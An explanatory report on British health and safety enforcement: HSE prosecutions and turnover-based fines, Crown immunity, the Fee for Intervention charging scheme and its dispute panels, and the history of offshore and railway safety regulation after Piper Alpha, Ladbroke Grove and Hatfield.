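The offences listed in section 33 include breaching the general duties or any health and safety regulation, obstructing an inspector, knowingly making certain false statements and disobeying a notice. In England and Wales the maximum penalty for breaching the general duties is an unlimited fine and, in the Crown Court, two years in prison, according to SDS Manager's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act (HSWA) 1974 Overview*.

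HSE prosecutes in its own name in England and Wales. Since 2022 its lawyers, rather than its inspectors, have decided whether to prosecute. They apply the same code as the Crown Prosecution Service, asking whether the evidence gives a realistic prospect of conviction and then whether a prosecution would be in the public interest. That service's inspectorate, HMCPSI, found in 2025 that the quality of the lawyers' decisions was strong, but that the legal team's rapid growth had left some lawyers and operational staff unsure what to expect of each other. When a death may amount to manslaughter, the police lead the investigation until they are satisfied that it does not.

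HSE expects to prosecute when a breach causes a death, a firm disobeys a notice, or someone deliberately lies about a significant risk or intentionally obstructs an inspector. It may also prosecute to deter others. It can prosecute whether or not it has issued a notice over the same facts, so inspectors are told to treat the evidence behind every notice as if a court might see it.

Many cases do escalate, though. Inspectors visited Nofax Enterprises repeatedly and served it with nine notices before the case reached court. The judge said that risks had continued for a long time, that the company had made no appropriate changes, and that its safety management had failed throughout the organisation (HSE). The case shows that a firm may collect several notices without changing how it works. The first notice will only have an effect if the firm believes it could be prosecuted.

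In Scotland an inspector can serve the same notices but cannot start a prosecution. Section 18 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* rules it out, in keeping with the general Scottish practice of leaving prosecutions to a public prosecutor. HSE sends a report to the Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service, which decides whether to prosecute. This means a body outside HSE judges whether its evidence is good enough. In England and Wales HSE keeps control of its priorities, but investigators and prosecutors work for the same organisation, and HSE's management determines how independent they are of each other.

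Under section 37, a director or manager is guilty as well as the company if the company committed the offence with that person's consent or connivance, or through their neglect. Connivance means knowing about the breach and letting it happen. Neglect is the easiest of the three to prove, but it still requires evidence of what the director should have done. This is simple to show when the owner of a small firm is in the workshop every day, but harder in a large company, where the board may be several layers of management away. Under the HSE model, inspectors are therefore told to look at the whole chain of management.

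### How courts set the fine

Courts decide the sentence, and HSE does not keep the fines. Courts in England and Wales must follow the sentencing guidelines unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice (HSE). The Sentencing Council writes the guidelines and introduced one for health and safety offences in February 2016. That guideline ties the fine to the company's turnover, so that a large company cannot treat it as a minor expense.

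The court first decides how blameworthy the company was, from low to very high. It then places the harm in one of four categories, according to how serious an injury the company risked and how likely that injury was. A table for each size of company gives a starting point and a range for the fine.

Take the unguarded lathe again, and suppose the firm has a turnover of £15 million. It ignored a warning, which suggests high culpability. Someone could have died, and the court thinks the likelihood was medium, which gives harm category 2. The 2016 tables give these figures for high culpability and category 2:

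| Turnover | Starting point | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £2 million | £54,000 | £30,000–£110,000 |
| £2 million–£10 million | £100,000 | £50,000–£450,000 |
| £10 million–£50 million | £450,000 | £220,000–£1.2 million |
| £50 million and over | £1.1 million | £550,000–£2.9 million |

The court starts at £450,000. It can raise the figure if the firm has earlier convictions or neglected safety to save money, and lower it if the firm has a good record or cooperated well. It then checks the result against the firm's finances. If it settles on £450,000 and the firm pleaded guilty at the first opportunity, the usual reduction of one third brings the fine to £300,000, or 2% of turnover. If the lathe had injured someone, the court would have had to consider moving up a category or further up the range.

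The bands produce awkward jumps. A firm with a turnover of £9.9 million has a starting fine of £100,000, while one with £10.1 million has a starting fine of £450,000 for the same offence. The ranges overlap, so a judge can narrow the difference. Turnover is also a poor guide to what a firm can pay, because a wholesaler may have large sales but thin profits. This is one reason for the final check on finances.

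### What the numbers show

HSE completes fewer prosecutions than it did before the pandemic. The number fell 40%, from 361 in 2018/19 to 216 in 2022/23, according to figures in the British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year*. It has since partly recovered. Bridges's *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks* takes its 2025/26 totals from HSE's annual report.

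| Year | Prosecutions completed | Conviction rate | Fines | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 290 | – | – | – |
| 2022/23 | 216 | 94% | – | – |
| 2023/24 | 248 | 92% | – | About 7,000 |
| 2024/25 | 246 | 96% | Over £33 million | Over 4,400 |
| 2025/26 | 265 | – | Over £34 million | Over 4,800 |

Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026) reports different figures from HSE's annual meeting in July 2026: 250 prosecutions, an 88% conviction rate and £34.5 million in fines. These may have been provisional or covered a different 12 months. If the conviction rate is right, about 30 prosecutions failed, compared with about 10 in 2024/25. The increase need not mean that HSE's lawyers did worse, because a prosecutor can keep the rate near 100% by taking only the easiest cases.

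Fines in 2024/25 averaged about £140,000 per conviction. In 1970 the average was £40, less than £1,000 in today's money, so fines are now much higher, as the Robens committee urged. A few very large fines probably raise the average, and most convicted firms likely pay less.

The total number of notices fell by more than a third in a single year. Improvement notices fell from 5,200 to 3,200 and prohibition notices from 1,800 to 1,200 (Rak and Desbordes, *HSE Annual Statistics and Report 2025*, 2025). British workplaces probably did not become that much safer in 12 months. HSE reorganised its inspectors that year and spent more time than planned on training them, which may explain some of the fall. The total depends on how many firms inspectors visit, which firms they choose and how strict they are, as well as on how firms behave, so it is weak evidence by itself of whether enforcement prevents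 injuries.

Most inspections do not end in a notice. In 2024/25 HSE made more than 1,700 checks on how employers controlled noise and served just over 100 improvement notices, about one for every 17 checks (HSE). Serious cases take time. In 2025/26 HSE finished 80 of the 96 investigations into fatal incidents that were due within 12 months of HSE taking the lead, and any prosecution had to follow the investigation (HSE).

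### Enforcing against the government

None of these sanctions works against the Crown, which includes government departments and the armed forces. The Act's safety duties apply to them, but its sections on notices and offences do not. If the unguarded lathe stood in a Ministry of Defence workshop, an inspector could serve only a notice without legal force, which the ministry could ignore without committing an offence. If a worker then died, HSE could issue a formal censure, which records that it would have prosecuted any other employer. Individual civil servants can still be prosecuted for their own conduct.

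The system therefore relies on embarrassment and on ministers' willingness to put things right. That may be enough for a department that cares about its reputation, but an inspector has little leverage over one that disputes the risk or says it cannot afford the repair. HSE is also a Crown body, so the same immunity covers the explosives and hydrogen experiments at its laboratory.

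## Charging firms for regulation: Fee for Intervention and other cost recovery

HSE can keep the money it charges firms for its time, but not the fines that courts impose. Operators in permissioned industries, such as offshore oil and large chemical sites, pay for HSE's work whether or not they have done anything wrong. Under Fee for Intervention (FFI), which began in October 2012, other firms pay only if an inspector finds them in material breach of the law. FFI also applies to Crown bodies, so HSE can bill government departments even though it cannot prosecute them.

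### Fees that every operator pays

HSE bills permissioned industries mainly by the hour. It sets a separate rate for each type of work, aiming to recover the full cost without making a significant surplus, and a minister approved the latest increases. HSE has charged these rates since 1 April 2026:

| Work | Rate per hour |
|---|---|
| Offshore installations | £332 |
| Wind and marine energy | £253 |
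| Chemical sites under COMAH | £218 |
| Onshore oil and gas wells | £210 |
| FFI | £188 |
| Gas networks and pipelines | £178 |
| Explosives | £149 |

HSE would charge an offshore operator £33,200 for 100 hours spent assessing its safety case, and a chemical company £21,800 for 100 hours spent on its safety report. The rates differ partly because they include different amounts of general work, such as meetings with the industry, according to the minutes of HSE's January 2026 board meeting.

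The case for these fees is that companies that create large risks should pay to have those risks regulated. Being charged does not imply wrongdoing, and operators with good records still pay. FFI is more contentious because the bill depends on an inspector's opinion that the firm has broken the law.

### From a breach to an invoice

HSE's *What is fee for intervention?* explains that a firm owes a fee only if it is breaking or has broken health and safety law, and an inspector tells it so in writing. The inspector does this in a notification of contravention, which must state that a fee is payable. If the inspector only gives advice, even in writing, the firm pays nothing.

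Once there is a material breach, HSE charges for the whole original visit, including time spent on things that were in order. It also charges for writing reports, getting specialist advice, interviewing workers, helping the firm put things right and taking enforcement action.

Suppose an inspector spends four hours at a bakery and finds workers sweeping up flour with dry brushes. The inspector then spends three hours on the letter and records, an occupational hygienist spends three hours on the case, and checking that the bakery has fixed the problem takes another two. The bill for 12 hours at £188 an hour is £2,256.

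The hourly rate was £124 in the scheme's early years (Stone Specialist's *HSE Fee for Intervention is effective and should stay, says report*), so the same 12 hours would have cost £1,488. This is close to HSE's own 2012 example, quoted in WorkNest's *Fee for Intervention*, of £1,500 for a visit that ended in a notice. The rate has since risen by about 52%. The largest single increase seems to have been in April 2019, from £129 to £154 (Out-Law's *HSE increases fee for intervention charge for firms*).

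A team separate from the inspectors invoices firms every two months, listing the time each member of staff spent on each activity, and firms have 30 days to pay (HSE's *Paying fee for intervention invoices*).

A firm that objects must first send the team a query. If the answer doesn't satisfy it, the firm has 21 days to dispute the invoice in writing. A panel of a lawyer and two people with practical experience of managing health and safety then decides whether the law allows the charge, whether the time was reasonable and whether HSE recorded it correctly. A firm that wins gets back any money it has paid, but one that loses must also pay for the panel's time, according to HSE's *What if I don't agree with my invoice?* This may discourage a small firm from disputing a bill of £2,256.

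A firm can appeal to a tribunal against an improvement or prohibition notice, but not against a notification of contravention. Disputing the bill is therefore its main formal way to contest the inspector's opinion, short of going to the High Court. A lawyer also warned in Out-Law that if a firm pays without a challenge, others could later cite the payment as evidence of a poor safety record.

### How much of HSE's spending the fees cover

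Fees brought in £94 million in 2024/25, about 30% of HSE's spending. The government provided £206 million, and HSE earned smaller sums from rent, laboratory sales and other sources. HSE's accounts compare the income from each main charge with the cost of the work:

| Charge | Income, 2024/25 | Cost | Share of cost recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biocides and plant protection products | £20.5 million | £24.0 million | 85% |
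| Offshore safety | £17.9 million | £17.7 million | 101% |
| FFI | £17.2 million | £17.3 million | 99% |
| COMAH | £8.9 million | £10.1 million | 88% |
| Chemical registration (UK REACH) | £5.8 million | £5.6 million | 104% |

Most of the remaining fees, £20.7 million, came from the Building Safety Regulator, which has since left HSE.

The COMAH shortfall shows a weakness of charging by the hour. HSE attributed it mainly to staff turnover, which left it with fewer people than planned and with trainees in place of experienced staff. When a regulator that charges this way loses a specialist, it also loses the fees that person would have brought in, while many of its other costs stay the same.

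FFI covered only about 5.5% of HSE's spending, but at the 2024 rate of £174 an hour, that represents nearly 99,000 hours of inspection work. HSE cannot collect everything it is owed. Across all its activities, it waived or abandoned 1,368 claims worth £1.7 million that year, including debts from firms in liquidation or administration.

### The incentive to find breaches

In his 2014 review of HSE, Temple found that people objected to HSE's dependence on income from FFI, though few objected to the principle that lawbreakers should pay. FFI had raised £2.7 million in its first six months, and HSE's financial plans would have been about £20 million a year short without it. Firms suspected that inspectors would pick well-established companies that could afford to pay and then look for technical breaches.

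Goal-setting law makes this suspicion harder to dispel, because an inspector often has to judge whether a further precaution was reasonably practicable, whereas a speed camera only measures a car's speed. HSE can recover £2,256 if the inspector writes the bakery a notification of contravention, but nothing if the inspector only gives advice. Temple called it "a dangerous model" to link a regulator's funding to its income from "fines". He recommended phasing out FFI unless the government could break the link or show that the benefits outweighed the harm, but he also said that HSE should not lose money overall as a result.

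HSE replied that FFI recovers costs and is not a penalty. It also pointed out that the money went first to the Treasury, which capped how much HSE could get back. According to Mondaq's *Fee for intervention going strong four years on*, FFI income fell short of the caps, which were £10 million for 2012/13, £17 million for 2013/14, £23 million for 2014/15 and £11 million for 2015/16. HSE could therefore still gain from each additional pound of FFI income in those years, so the caps did not remove the incentive.

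HSE's stronger reply was the lack of evidence that inspectors had changed their behaviour. HSE's own monitoring in 2013 concluded that inspectors were following its existing enforcement policy, and Temple saw no substantial evidence to the contrary. Later in 2014, a review panel chaired by Alan Harding, a professor of public policy at the University of Liverpool, also found no evidence that FFI had influenced enforcement decisions. Out-Law's *Health and safety watchdog's 'fee for intervention' scheme has been effective* reports that the panel concluded no viable alternative would shift the cost from taxpayers to lawbreakers. Judith Hackitt, HSE's chair, said the review gave HSE confidence that it should keep the scheme.

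Harding's panel included a trade union official and a representative of small businesses, but also an official from HSE's sponsor department. The panel did no research and relied on HSE's, according to Construction Management. Its finding is therefore weaker than it sounds. A better test would have compared similar firms before and after October 2012 to see whether inspectors wrote more letters about the same faults.

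The panel also reported that FFI was unpopular even among inspectors (The Construction Index's *HSE recommended to keep FFI*). The solicitor Richard Voke reports that the inspectors' union, Prospect, blamed the loss of experienced colleagues on "difficulties caused by FFI" and budget cuts. Inspectors who dislike the scheme seem unlikely to look for chances to charge fees. Some may give advice when they should write a letter, which would save the firm from a bill but leave no formal record of the breach.

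There is better evidence that money influenced the design of the scheme. The panel considered charging only firms that received an enforcement notice, which would have exempted those that received only a letter. It rejected this option because it thought it would be less fair and harder for inspectors to manage, and because HSE would lose income. LRB Consulting's *Fee for Intervention* reproduces the panel's conclusions, which give these reasons. The panel also urged HSE never to set revenue targets or let FFI income affect the number of inspectors or their choice of visits.

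FFI income rose by 12% in 2024/25, to £17.2 million, although the number of notices fell by more than a third. Several things could explain this. Firms pay after a letter as well as after a notice, the hourly rate changes most years, and HSE said its inspectors had spent slightly longer on visits where they found breaches. HSE could also have been charging more for less serious faults. The evidence so far doesn't show that inspectors look for breaches to raise money, but nobody seems to have tested this well enough to rule it out.

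FFI's effect on safety is just as uncertain. Ministers hoped that the prospect of paying a fee would encourage firms to comply and stop them undercutting competitors by neglecting safety. Harding's panel found some evidence that FFI gave firms an incentive to manage safety better, but said it was too early to judge definitively.

### What firms stop telling inspectors

Before FFI, an employer who was unsure about a second machine might have asked a visiting inspector to look at it. Now the employer could have to pay for the whole visit if the inspector finds a material breach. Firms told Temple that this had made them reluctant to ask for advice or prolong a visit. He thought this could do serious damage, because inspectors and firms had previously worked out suitable precautions together, which others in the same industry could then adopt.

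HSE replies, correctly, that advice is free, but an employer cannot know in advance whether the inspector will give advice or issue a notification of contravention. Harding's panel found that inspectors and firms generally continued to work together, and in HSE's 2024/25 survey, 91% of duty holders said the outcome of their visit was proportionate to the risks. Neither finding measures how often firms decided not to ask HSE a question.

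There is better evidence that businesses became less candid than that inspectors chase fees, because Temple heard about the loss of candour directly from businesses. But those businesses had a reason to complain, and Temple chaired the manufacturers' trade body. Manufacturers had paid about £4.2 million of the £10.7 million collected by January 2014. The businesses' testimony makes the harm believable but doesn't show how large it is.

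Temple's complaint about the size of the bills does not need survey evidence, because the fee depends on how long the regulator's work takes. An inspector can recognise an unguarded lathe in minutes, but a firm that has tried to control an unusual chemical process and fallen slightly short may need days of specialists' time. The second firm can receive the larger bill even if its breach is less serious. This is consistent with recovering costs, but it makes the fee a poor measure of blame.

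### Who judges the bill

The critics' most successful objection was that HSE judged disputes about its own charges. Under the original system, the final panel consisted of two HSE managers and one independent person, whom HSE appointed. A firm that lost could have to pay for the panel's time, but one that won had no right to recover its own costs, according to Kennedys' *FFI scheme*. In 2014, when no dispute had yet reached the panel, Temple urged HSE to add an independent person to the earlier stage as well, where an HSE manager reviewed the case.

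In August 2014 HSE sent a notification of contravention to OCS Group UK, a company that provides cleaning and other services to businesses. OCS challenged the notification through HSE's process and failed, then applied for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. The company accepted the principle of FFI but objected to the way HSE handled disputes.

In September 2016 Mr Justice Kerr allowed OCS's case to proceed, saying it was arguable that HSE was unlawfully acting as "judge in its own cause", according to *HSE’s Fee for Intervention Appeals process to be judicially reviewed* (2016) by Temple Garden Chambers, the chambers of OCS's barrister. HSE settled shortly before a hearing planned for 8 March 2017 (SHP, *HSE settles judicial review brought by OCS Group before High Court hearing*, 2017). An HSE spokesperson said that HSE had always kept the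 process under review and that the time was right to make it completely independent (quoted in Designing Buildings, *Fee for intervention FFI*).

The present panel, which has no HSE members, took over on 1 September 2017. Firms also gained a right to see the evidence behind the charge, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2018). The case was settled before the court could rule on the old system, but HSE's decision to replace it suggests that the objection was sound.

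About four years after FFI began, HSE had upheld 39% of queries and its panel had upheld 19.5% of disputes, according to Mondaq. Firms therefore often had good reason to check their bills. The low success rate at the panel does not prove bias, because HSE may already have corrected the clearest mistakes at the query stage.

HSE did not make the same change for permissioned industries. An offshore or chemical operator that disputes a bill goes first to HSE's cost recovery team, then to a senior manager who has not worked on the case. The last stage is a panel of three senior HSE officials and one outsider, with an HSE official in the chair, according to HSE's *Query or dispute a cost recovery invoice*. The operator may appear in person if the chair and the outsider decide that the case deserves a hearing. HSE can bill these operators without accusing them of a breach, so their reputations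 are less at stake. But the bills for an assessor's time can still be large, and a panel made up mostly of HSE officials decides whether the hours were reasonable.

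## Offshore oil and railways: two industries moved into HSE, one moved out

Ministers gave HSE responsibility for railway safety in 1990 and for offshore oil and gas in 1991, in both cases after disasters. HSE still regulates offshore safety. Responsibility for railway safety moved in 2006 to a regulator that also sets the budget of the company running the track.

### The North Sea before Piper Alpha

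The drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in 1965 and killed 13 workers. Parliament responded with a 1971 Act, and Department of Energy inspectors later enforced detailed safety rules under it. The department also oversaw oil production, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice.

In 1980 a committee under J. H. Burgoyne agreed that a single agency should regulate offshore safety. Most members wanted it to be the Department of Energy, but a minority preferred HSE. The government followed the majority but made almost no progress on the committee's other main proposal, to replace detailed rules with goals.

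On the evening of 6 July 1988, a pump on the Piper Alpha platform that handled condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas, stopped working. The night shift tried to start a second pump, not knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance and that the plate covering the opening was not leak-tight. Condensate escaped and exploded. This is only the most likely sequence, because key witnesses died and most of the equipment stayed on the seabed.

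The explosion cut the main power and disabled the control room. The platform routinely kept its diesel fire pumps on manual while divers were working, so they did not start automatically. Neighbouring platforms went on sending gas into the fire. Many of the men waited in the accommodation block, and nobody organised an attempt to lead them out. Of the 226 men on board, 61 survived, most of them by climbing down ropes and hoses or jumping into the sea. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers.

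The Scottish judge Lord Cullen led a 13-month public inquiry and reported in November 1990. He criticised the operator, Occidental, for its permit-to-work system, the paperwork that should have told the night shift about the missing valve. The system had also failed before a fatal accident in 1987. The Department of Energy had investigated that death and a court had fined Occidental, but the company had not fixed the problem.

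The department's inspectors had visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, shortly before the disaster. Cullen called their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use" (Vielvoye, 1990) because they had missed obvious faults. He blamed persistent understaffing and inadequate guidance, but he also doubted that this kind of inspection could work at all. An inspector who samples equipment may find a blocked sprinkler without learning whether managers would have found it themselves.

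MPs disagreed about how many inspectors the department had. Frank Dobson, Labour's energy spokesman, said in November 1990 that it had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and in March 1991 that it had six. The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, said the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. The two men were probably counting different groups. Wakeham accepted that the department had struggled to recruit, and said it had raised specialists' pay by 23%.

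### Why Cullen chose HSE

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. The most important were that every installation should have a safety case and that a single body within HSE should regulate offshore safety.

Cullen did not justify the transfer as a cure for the department's conflict of interest, though people often explain it that way. According to Hansard (1990), Wakeham told MPs that Cullen had chosen HSE "on balance", had not based the choice on independence, and had found no evidence that the department put production before safety. Wakeham was defending his own department, but he published the report the same day, so MPs could check his account against it.

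Cullen's stronger objection, in passages that Dobson quoted in Hansard (1991), was that the department's policy had cut offshore regulation off from modern practice and set it back by many years. HSE had meanwhile gained experience of assessing safety reports from chemical plants, which face similar risks of fire and explosion. Cullen also wanted the offshore regulator to keep its own identity within HSE, with specialist inspectors and a chief executive who reported directly to HSE's director general.

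### The transfer and the first safety cases

HSE's Offshore Safety Division opened in April 1991 under Tony Barrell, previously head of HSE's technology division. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, reported that the division had grown from about 100 staff to 226 in its first year, including 108 inspectors, and aimed for 400 staff by 1994. The government planned to raise its budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. Because the transfer brought both a new employer and much more money, it is hard to say which mattered more.

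At first HSE enforced offshore law as an agent of the Employment Department. The Offshore Safety Act 1992 gave HSE that power in its own right. A second Act that year protected offshore safety representatives from dismissal for doing their job. Some MPs had reported that oil workers feared losing work if they asked questions about safety.

New regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. Owners had six months to submit safety cases for existing installations, and from 30 November 1995 they could not operate them without HSE's acceptance. By contrast, the onshore rules then required chemical companies only to give HSE certain information. Barrell argued that it would make no sense to demand proof that an installation was safe and then not decide whether the proof was good enough. He also pointed out that offshore workers are unusually vulnerable because they are isolated and fires can spread quickly.

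HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the first round of assessments. All 216 safety cases for existing installations arrived on time, but by March 1995 HSE had completed only 92 of the 118 assessments it had planned to finish by then. It had also sent companies 588 notes about problems that would or might prevent acceptance.

In a small sample of cases, only about 10% of the notes led to changes in equipment or significant changes in management. Companies answered the rest by explaining their case better or sending more information. But some changes were large, and one cost about £8 million. The owner of one drilling rig withdrew its safety case after HSE questioned whether the risk to workers was tolerable, and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. HSE argued that companies had also fixed problems before submitting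 their cases because they knew assessors would look for them, which is plausible, though nobody measured it.

The industry spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion complying with the regulations by the end of 1995. HSE looked at 13 installations whose safety cases estimated the risk before and after planned improvements. Expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19, and three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction. These were the companies' own calculations, based partly on work they had not yet done, and HSE said the regulations were probably not the only cause.

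Managers gave a similarly mixed account to researchers from Aberdeen University. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly changed how they managed safety, while most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. Many complained about paperwork. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said compulsory safety cases made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks. More than a fifth wrongly thought HSE wrote the safety cases.

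Charles Woolfson, a critic of the industry, argued in Times Higher Education that oil companies had effectively vetoed successive sets of regulations in negotiation with the regulator and resisted any rule with a specific target. Goal-setting law is open to this criticism because companies can support the general goal while opposing any rule precise enough for an inspector to check.

### Accidents and leaks since 1991

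No British platform has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since HSE took over. According to HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022), four offshore workers died in accidents from 2012 to 2021, not counting helicopter flights. The rate of reported injuries fell from 469 to 317 per 100,000 workers over the same period.

Injury figures are a poor guide to the risk of another Piper Alpha, since most injuries come from ordinary accidents such as falls. Leaks of oil and gas are a better guide because they can lead to fires and explosions. HSE grades leaks as minor, significant or major, and the table combines significant and major leaks. Its figures come from HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008*, Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks*, HSE's 2021 statistics and the *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report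 2025* (2026) from Offshore Energies UK (OEUK), the industry's trade body.

| Period | Significant and major leaks |
|---|---|
| 2001/02 | 113 |
| 2008/09 | 61 |
| 2009/10 | 85 |
| 2010/11 | 73 |
| 2012 | 47 |
| 2021 | 16 |
| 2024 | 27 |
| 2025 | 19 |

The last two rows include leaks of substances such as diesel and hydraulic oil, which the 2012 and 2021 figures leave out, so the apparent rise after 2021 may not be real. The 2024 and 2025 figures are also unvalidated.

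Britain produced much less oil and gas in 2021 than in 2012, which would reduce leaks even if platforms became no safer. HSE's overall rate was 67 leaks per million barrels of daily production in both years. HSE's data imply that serious leaks (those classed as significant or major) fell faster than production, from about 30 per million barrels a day in 2012 to about 12 in 2021. The overall rate stayed level mainly because HSE's 2021 total, unlike its 2012 total, includes 22 leaks of substances such as diesel and helicopter fuel.

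The most careful attempt to test the effect of safety cases covers an earlier period. In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp studied leaks from 1995 to 2011, allowing for each installation's age, type, location and water depth. They found that leaks fell by about 3.2% a year, and credited companies and the regulator. But the trend was no longer statistically significant once they included the oil price. Their data also start after the regulations did, so they could not compare leaks before and after. Nor could they distinguish the effect of safety cases from any steady improvement in technology.

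In 2018 HSE warned the industry that safety performance was stagnating, according to *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (HSE, 2025). In 2021 inspectors rated 26% of the topics they examined as poor or worse. The share was 30% in 2024, a year without any deaths, according to the training company Astutis. Inspectors visit weaker operators more often, so these percentages probably make the industry as a whole look worse than it is.

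The leak figures also depend on companies reporting honestly and carefully. HSE recorded in minutes from May 2025 that some operators were failing to report leaks correctly and had submitted reports only after HSE noticed (HSE, 2025). There were 17 leaks in the first three months of 2026, according to OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026). The only major one was a leak of 500 kg of hydraulic oil on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha.

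### The energy department's return

The energy department regained a role in offshore regulation in 2015, when Britain implemented a European directive written after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) make HSE and the Secretary of State jointly responsible for regulating the risk of major offshore accidents. They now work together as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, in which HSE deals with safety and OPRED, the department's environmental arm, deals with pollution.

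This arrangement differs from the one before Piper Alpha because a separate body, the North Sea Transition Authority, licenses exploration and production, and HSE keeps its own inspectors and powers. The two partners share an oversight board and sometimes inspect together, which makes sense because a blowout can both kill workers and pollute the sea.

The partnership is not a legal entity, so it cannot bill companies. HSE and OPRED bill separately, under different legislation. HSE charges one hourly rate, while OPRED has one rate for specialist staff and another for non-specialist staff. HSE acknowledges that this leads companies to ask how the charges work. Operators also have to deal with two organisations about the same accident risk.

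### The railways enter HSE and then break up

The Railway Inspectorate dates from 1840. By the 1980s it belonged to the Department of Transport, which also funded British Rail, the state-owned railway. Ministers moved the inspectorate to HSE after the King's Cross fire and a collision near Clapham Junction in London in December 1988, which killed 35 people after faulty wiring stopped a signal from turning red. As with offshore oil, the move took inspectors away from a department with a financial interest in the industry.

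From 1994 the government split British Rail into about 100 companies, which it sold or let under contract. Railtrack owned the track and signals, other companies ran the trains, and contractors did most of the maintenance. A separate Rail Regulator controlled what Railtrack could charge.

HSE assessed Railtrack's safety case, and Railtrack assessed the safety cases of the train companies, which were its customers. This saved HSE work but gave a company with commercial interests part of a regulator's job. New regulations ended the arrangement in 2000 and required HSE to assess the train companies' safety cases itself.

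### Southall, Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield

In September 1997 an express train passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express had two safety systems that might have prevented the crash, but the one that warned drivers about signals was faulty and switched off, and the one that could stop the train automatically was not in use. John Uff, a barrister and engineer, led the public inquiry and directed most of his criticism at the rail companies.

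Uff could not hold hearings until the criminal case against the train operator had ended, two years after the crash. The hearings had been under way for about two weeks when another train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, a few miles away, on 5 October 1999. It hit an express almost head-on, and 31 people died. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times since 1993.

Lord Cullen led this inquiry too, and this time he criticised HSE. He found that its railway inspectors had been too slow to deal with the signalling outside Paddington station. He attributed their failings to a lack of resources, a lack of vigour in pursuing problems, and too much trust in the companies. He had found similar faults in the Department of Energy a decade earlier, so moving inspectors to HSE had not been enough to prevent them.

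In October 2000 a cracked rail broke under an express train near Hatfield, north of London, killing four people. Railtrack and its maintenance contractor had known about the cracks but had not replaced the rail. Railtrack did not know how many other rails were in the same condition, so it imposed more than 1,000 speed restrictions. Trains ran late for months, costs rose sharply, and Railtrack went into administration a year after the crash.

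Hatfield had no public inquiry. HSE led the technical investigation, overseen by an independent board, even though HSE had also regulated Railtrack's safety. In his second report on Ladbroke Grove, in 2001, Cullen recommended a separate body to investigate rail accidents. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch opened in 2005. It cannot prosecute, so it can look for causes without waiting for a trial. Cullen also considered taking safety regulation away from HSE, but recommended leaving it there under stronger leadership.

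### The 2004 review

The government overruled Cullen on that point in July 2004, when the Transport Secretary, Alistair Darling, published a review of the railways, *The Future of Rail*. It argued that too many organisations shared responsibility for the industry, and that one regulator should consider safety, reliability and cost together.

The case for joining them is that the same track affects all three. A worn rail can derail a train, cause delays and cost money to replace. Before 2006, HSE could demand work on the track while another regulator decided how much the track company could spend. The speed restrictions after Hatfield showed a second problem. Slower trains may be safer for the people on them, but some passengers will switch to cars, which are much more dangerous per mile. A regulator responsible only for safety on the railway has less reason to count the resulting road deaths.

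Opponents, including the rail unions, feared that a combined regulator would put cost ahead of safety. It would have to decide how much money the track company needed and then judge whether the company had spent enough on safety. If the regulator had set the budget too low, it would have a reason to overlook the consequences. The railway inspectors would also lose daily contact with HSE's other specialists. Supporters could reply that a regulator that controls the budget can make sure there is money for the safety work it demands.

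Parliament approved the change in the Railways Act 2005, and the inspectors moved to the Office of Rail Regulation, now the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), on 1 April 2006. They kept their powers under the 1974 Act, including notices and prosecution. Instead of a safety case, railway companies now need a certificate or authorisation based on their safety management system.

### The railways since 2006

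The fears of 2004 have not come true on the main line. The three accidents between 1997 and 2000 killed 42 people. From the transfer to the end of 2024, three passengers died in main-line train accidents, one each at Grayrigg in Cumbria, Carmont in Scotland and Talerddig in Wales. The Carmont derailment in 2020 also killed the driver and conductor.

ORR's record on trams is worse. It was already responsible for tram safety in November 2016, when a tram overturned on a sharp bend in Croydon, south London, and seven passengers died. The accident investigators recommended that ORR review how it supervised tramways. ORR prosecuted Transport for London and the tram's operator, and in 2023 a court fined them £10 million and £4 million respectively.

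Measures that began before ORR took over also helped make the main line safer. By the end of 2003 the industry had largely finished installing a system that automatically brakes trains at many red signals. Regulations from HSE's time required the system, and also required companies to withdraw or modify old carriages that crumpled in collisions. Network Rail, which replaced Railtrack in 2002, had also taken track maintenance back from contractors before ORR took over.

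### Comparing the two moves

The energy department had an interest in oil production before 1991, and ORR has to keep railway costs under control. Either role could make a regulator reluctant to demand expensive precautions. But Cullen found no evidence that the energy department had put production first, and the main-line record gives little sign that ORR has put cost first. There is better evidence that weak inspection resulted from understaffing, which Cullen found at both regulators, and from excessive trust in companies, which he found at HSE. Separating safety from economic interests may still be worthwhile, because workers and passengers are more likely to trust a regulator that has no other aim.

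HSE had more to offer the oil industry than the railways. Gas burns and explodes much the same way on a platform as in a chemical plant, so specialists and methods from onshore sites were useful offshore. Few other industries need railway signalling experts, and HSE's moved to ORR with the rest of the inspectorate. For other scientific work, ORR can pay HSE's Buxton laboratory, as it did for a review of its model for assessing safety management.

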